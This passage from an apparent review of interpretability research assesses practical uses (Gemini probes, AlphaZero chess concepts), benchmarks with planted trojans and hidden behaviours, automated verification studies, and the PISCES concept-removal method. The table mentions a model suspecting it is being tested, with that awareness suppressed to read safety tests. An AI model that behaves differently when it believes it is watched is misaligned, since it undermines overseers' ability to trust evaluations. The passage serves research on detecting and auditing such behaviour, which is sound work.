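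In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues used concept vectors to look for concepts that AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, used but human players didn't. They then taught some of these concepts to grandmasters. The 2022 survey called this goal "microscope AI", which means learning about a subject by studying a system that has mastered it.

| Case | Decision or product affected | Cheaper alternative | Who checked the result |
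|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on Gemini | They run in production | Text classifiers might catch some of the same misuse, but a large one costs more to run | The developer |
| Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How to read the safety tests; no change to the release | Reading answers reveals the suspicion, but not how the model would act without it | The developer |
| Chess concepts from AlphaZero | What the players learned | Studying the program's games | The researchers, with human players |
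| Induction heads and Mamba | The design of a new architecture | Trial and error might have led to a similar design | Later users of the architecture |

These cases make the strongest version of the charge hard to defend, because a method that runs in a major commercial product is useful to engineers. But the two language-model cases relied on directions in a layer's activations, which are among the simplest things an inner method can find. They don't show that circuits or large feature dictionaries are worth the resources they require.

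Another weakness, shown in the last column, is that outside researchers usually can't obtain the weights or activations of leading models, so they can't repeat the analysis. The developer therefore decides which internal tests to run and which results to publish. The published results may still be correct, but readers can't know how many other analyses found nothing, so they can't rule out cherry-picking.

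### The survey's demands

Räuker and colleagues also set out what the field should do differently, and by 2026 researchers had made progress on most of their demands.

The survey's demand for benchmarks has had the clearest response. In 2022 none were widely accepted, and researchers have since built tests with planted trojans, known circuits and hidden behaviours. The survey's hope for something like ImageNet, which gave image classification a common target and led to rapid improvement, hasn't been met. Barez and colleagues still describe widely accepted standards as lacking, partly because methods have different aims. An SAE might be judged by how well it reconstructs activations and a circuit by how well it preserves behaviour, and these scores can't be compared. The new benchmarks have usefully exposed weak methods, but so far they have done less to help produce strong ones.

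Progress on scale is more mixed. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters, far larger than the digit classifiers the survey criticized. But running a method on a large model is different from understanding it. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the largest models are much bigger. Many studies also examine how a model predicts a single token, as Orgad and colleagues point out, while people use models to write long answers.

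The survey called for automation so that people could check explanations instead of producing them. Language models now write most feature descriptions, and AI agents run whole experiments, but checking explanations is still a large job. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of perhaps 5%, without knowing which explanations have already passed other tests. For an SAE with 131,000 features, that sample would contain 6,550 descriptions and take about 546 hours to review at five minutes each.

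Automated research needs checking too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an AI system to read the reports and run the code of interpretability studies by people and by AI agents. Consistency checks failed 27.3% of the time on average, and checks of whether the code ran properly failed 60% of the time. Many of these failures came from missing software or mismatched data formats, which are weak evidence against the conclusions, but some results could not be reproduced, which is more serious.

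*Mechanist* (2026) sets AI systems a harder task. They are given a claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and must design and run their own tests. Three experts and two language models score the attempts and check that the systems test causal claims by intervening on the model instead of relying on correlations. This could eventually help with reproducibility as well as automation, because a claim that several systems confirm in different ways is less likely to depend on one team's choices.

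Researchers now combine methods routinely, as the survey recommended. PISCES, a 2025 method for removing a concept from a language model, works in three steps:

1. Use an SAE and automatic descriptions to find features for the concept, such as biological toxins.
2. Find the weights in the model's neuron blocks that write those features.
3. Rewrite those weights with the features reversed.

Barez and colleagues report that this reduces accuracy on questions about the concept almost to chance and damages other knowledge less than earlier methods did. The combination uses each method for what it does best, since the SAE only has to suggest where to edit, and tests of the edited model show whether the suggestion was right. But Barez and colleagues also warn that methods of this kind can leave knowledge that some prompts still recover, so low accuracy on direct questions doesn't prove that the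 concept is gone.

Räuker and colleagues considered practical debugging the most important demand, and it remains the least satisfied. They wanted engineers to use inner methods to find faults in real systems, especially faults that nobody had thought to look for. Most of the evidence since then comes from planted faults or from problems that people had already noticed. Orgad and colleagues say that engineers will want decisive evidence that these methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research don't yet have it. In a convincing case, an inner method would find an unplanted fault that ordinary testing had missed in a deployed model, engineers would fix it, and someone outside the company would confirm the result. None of the cases in the table comes close to meeting all these conditions.
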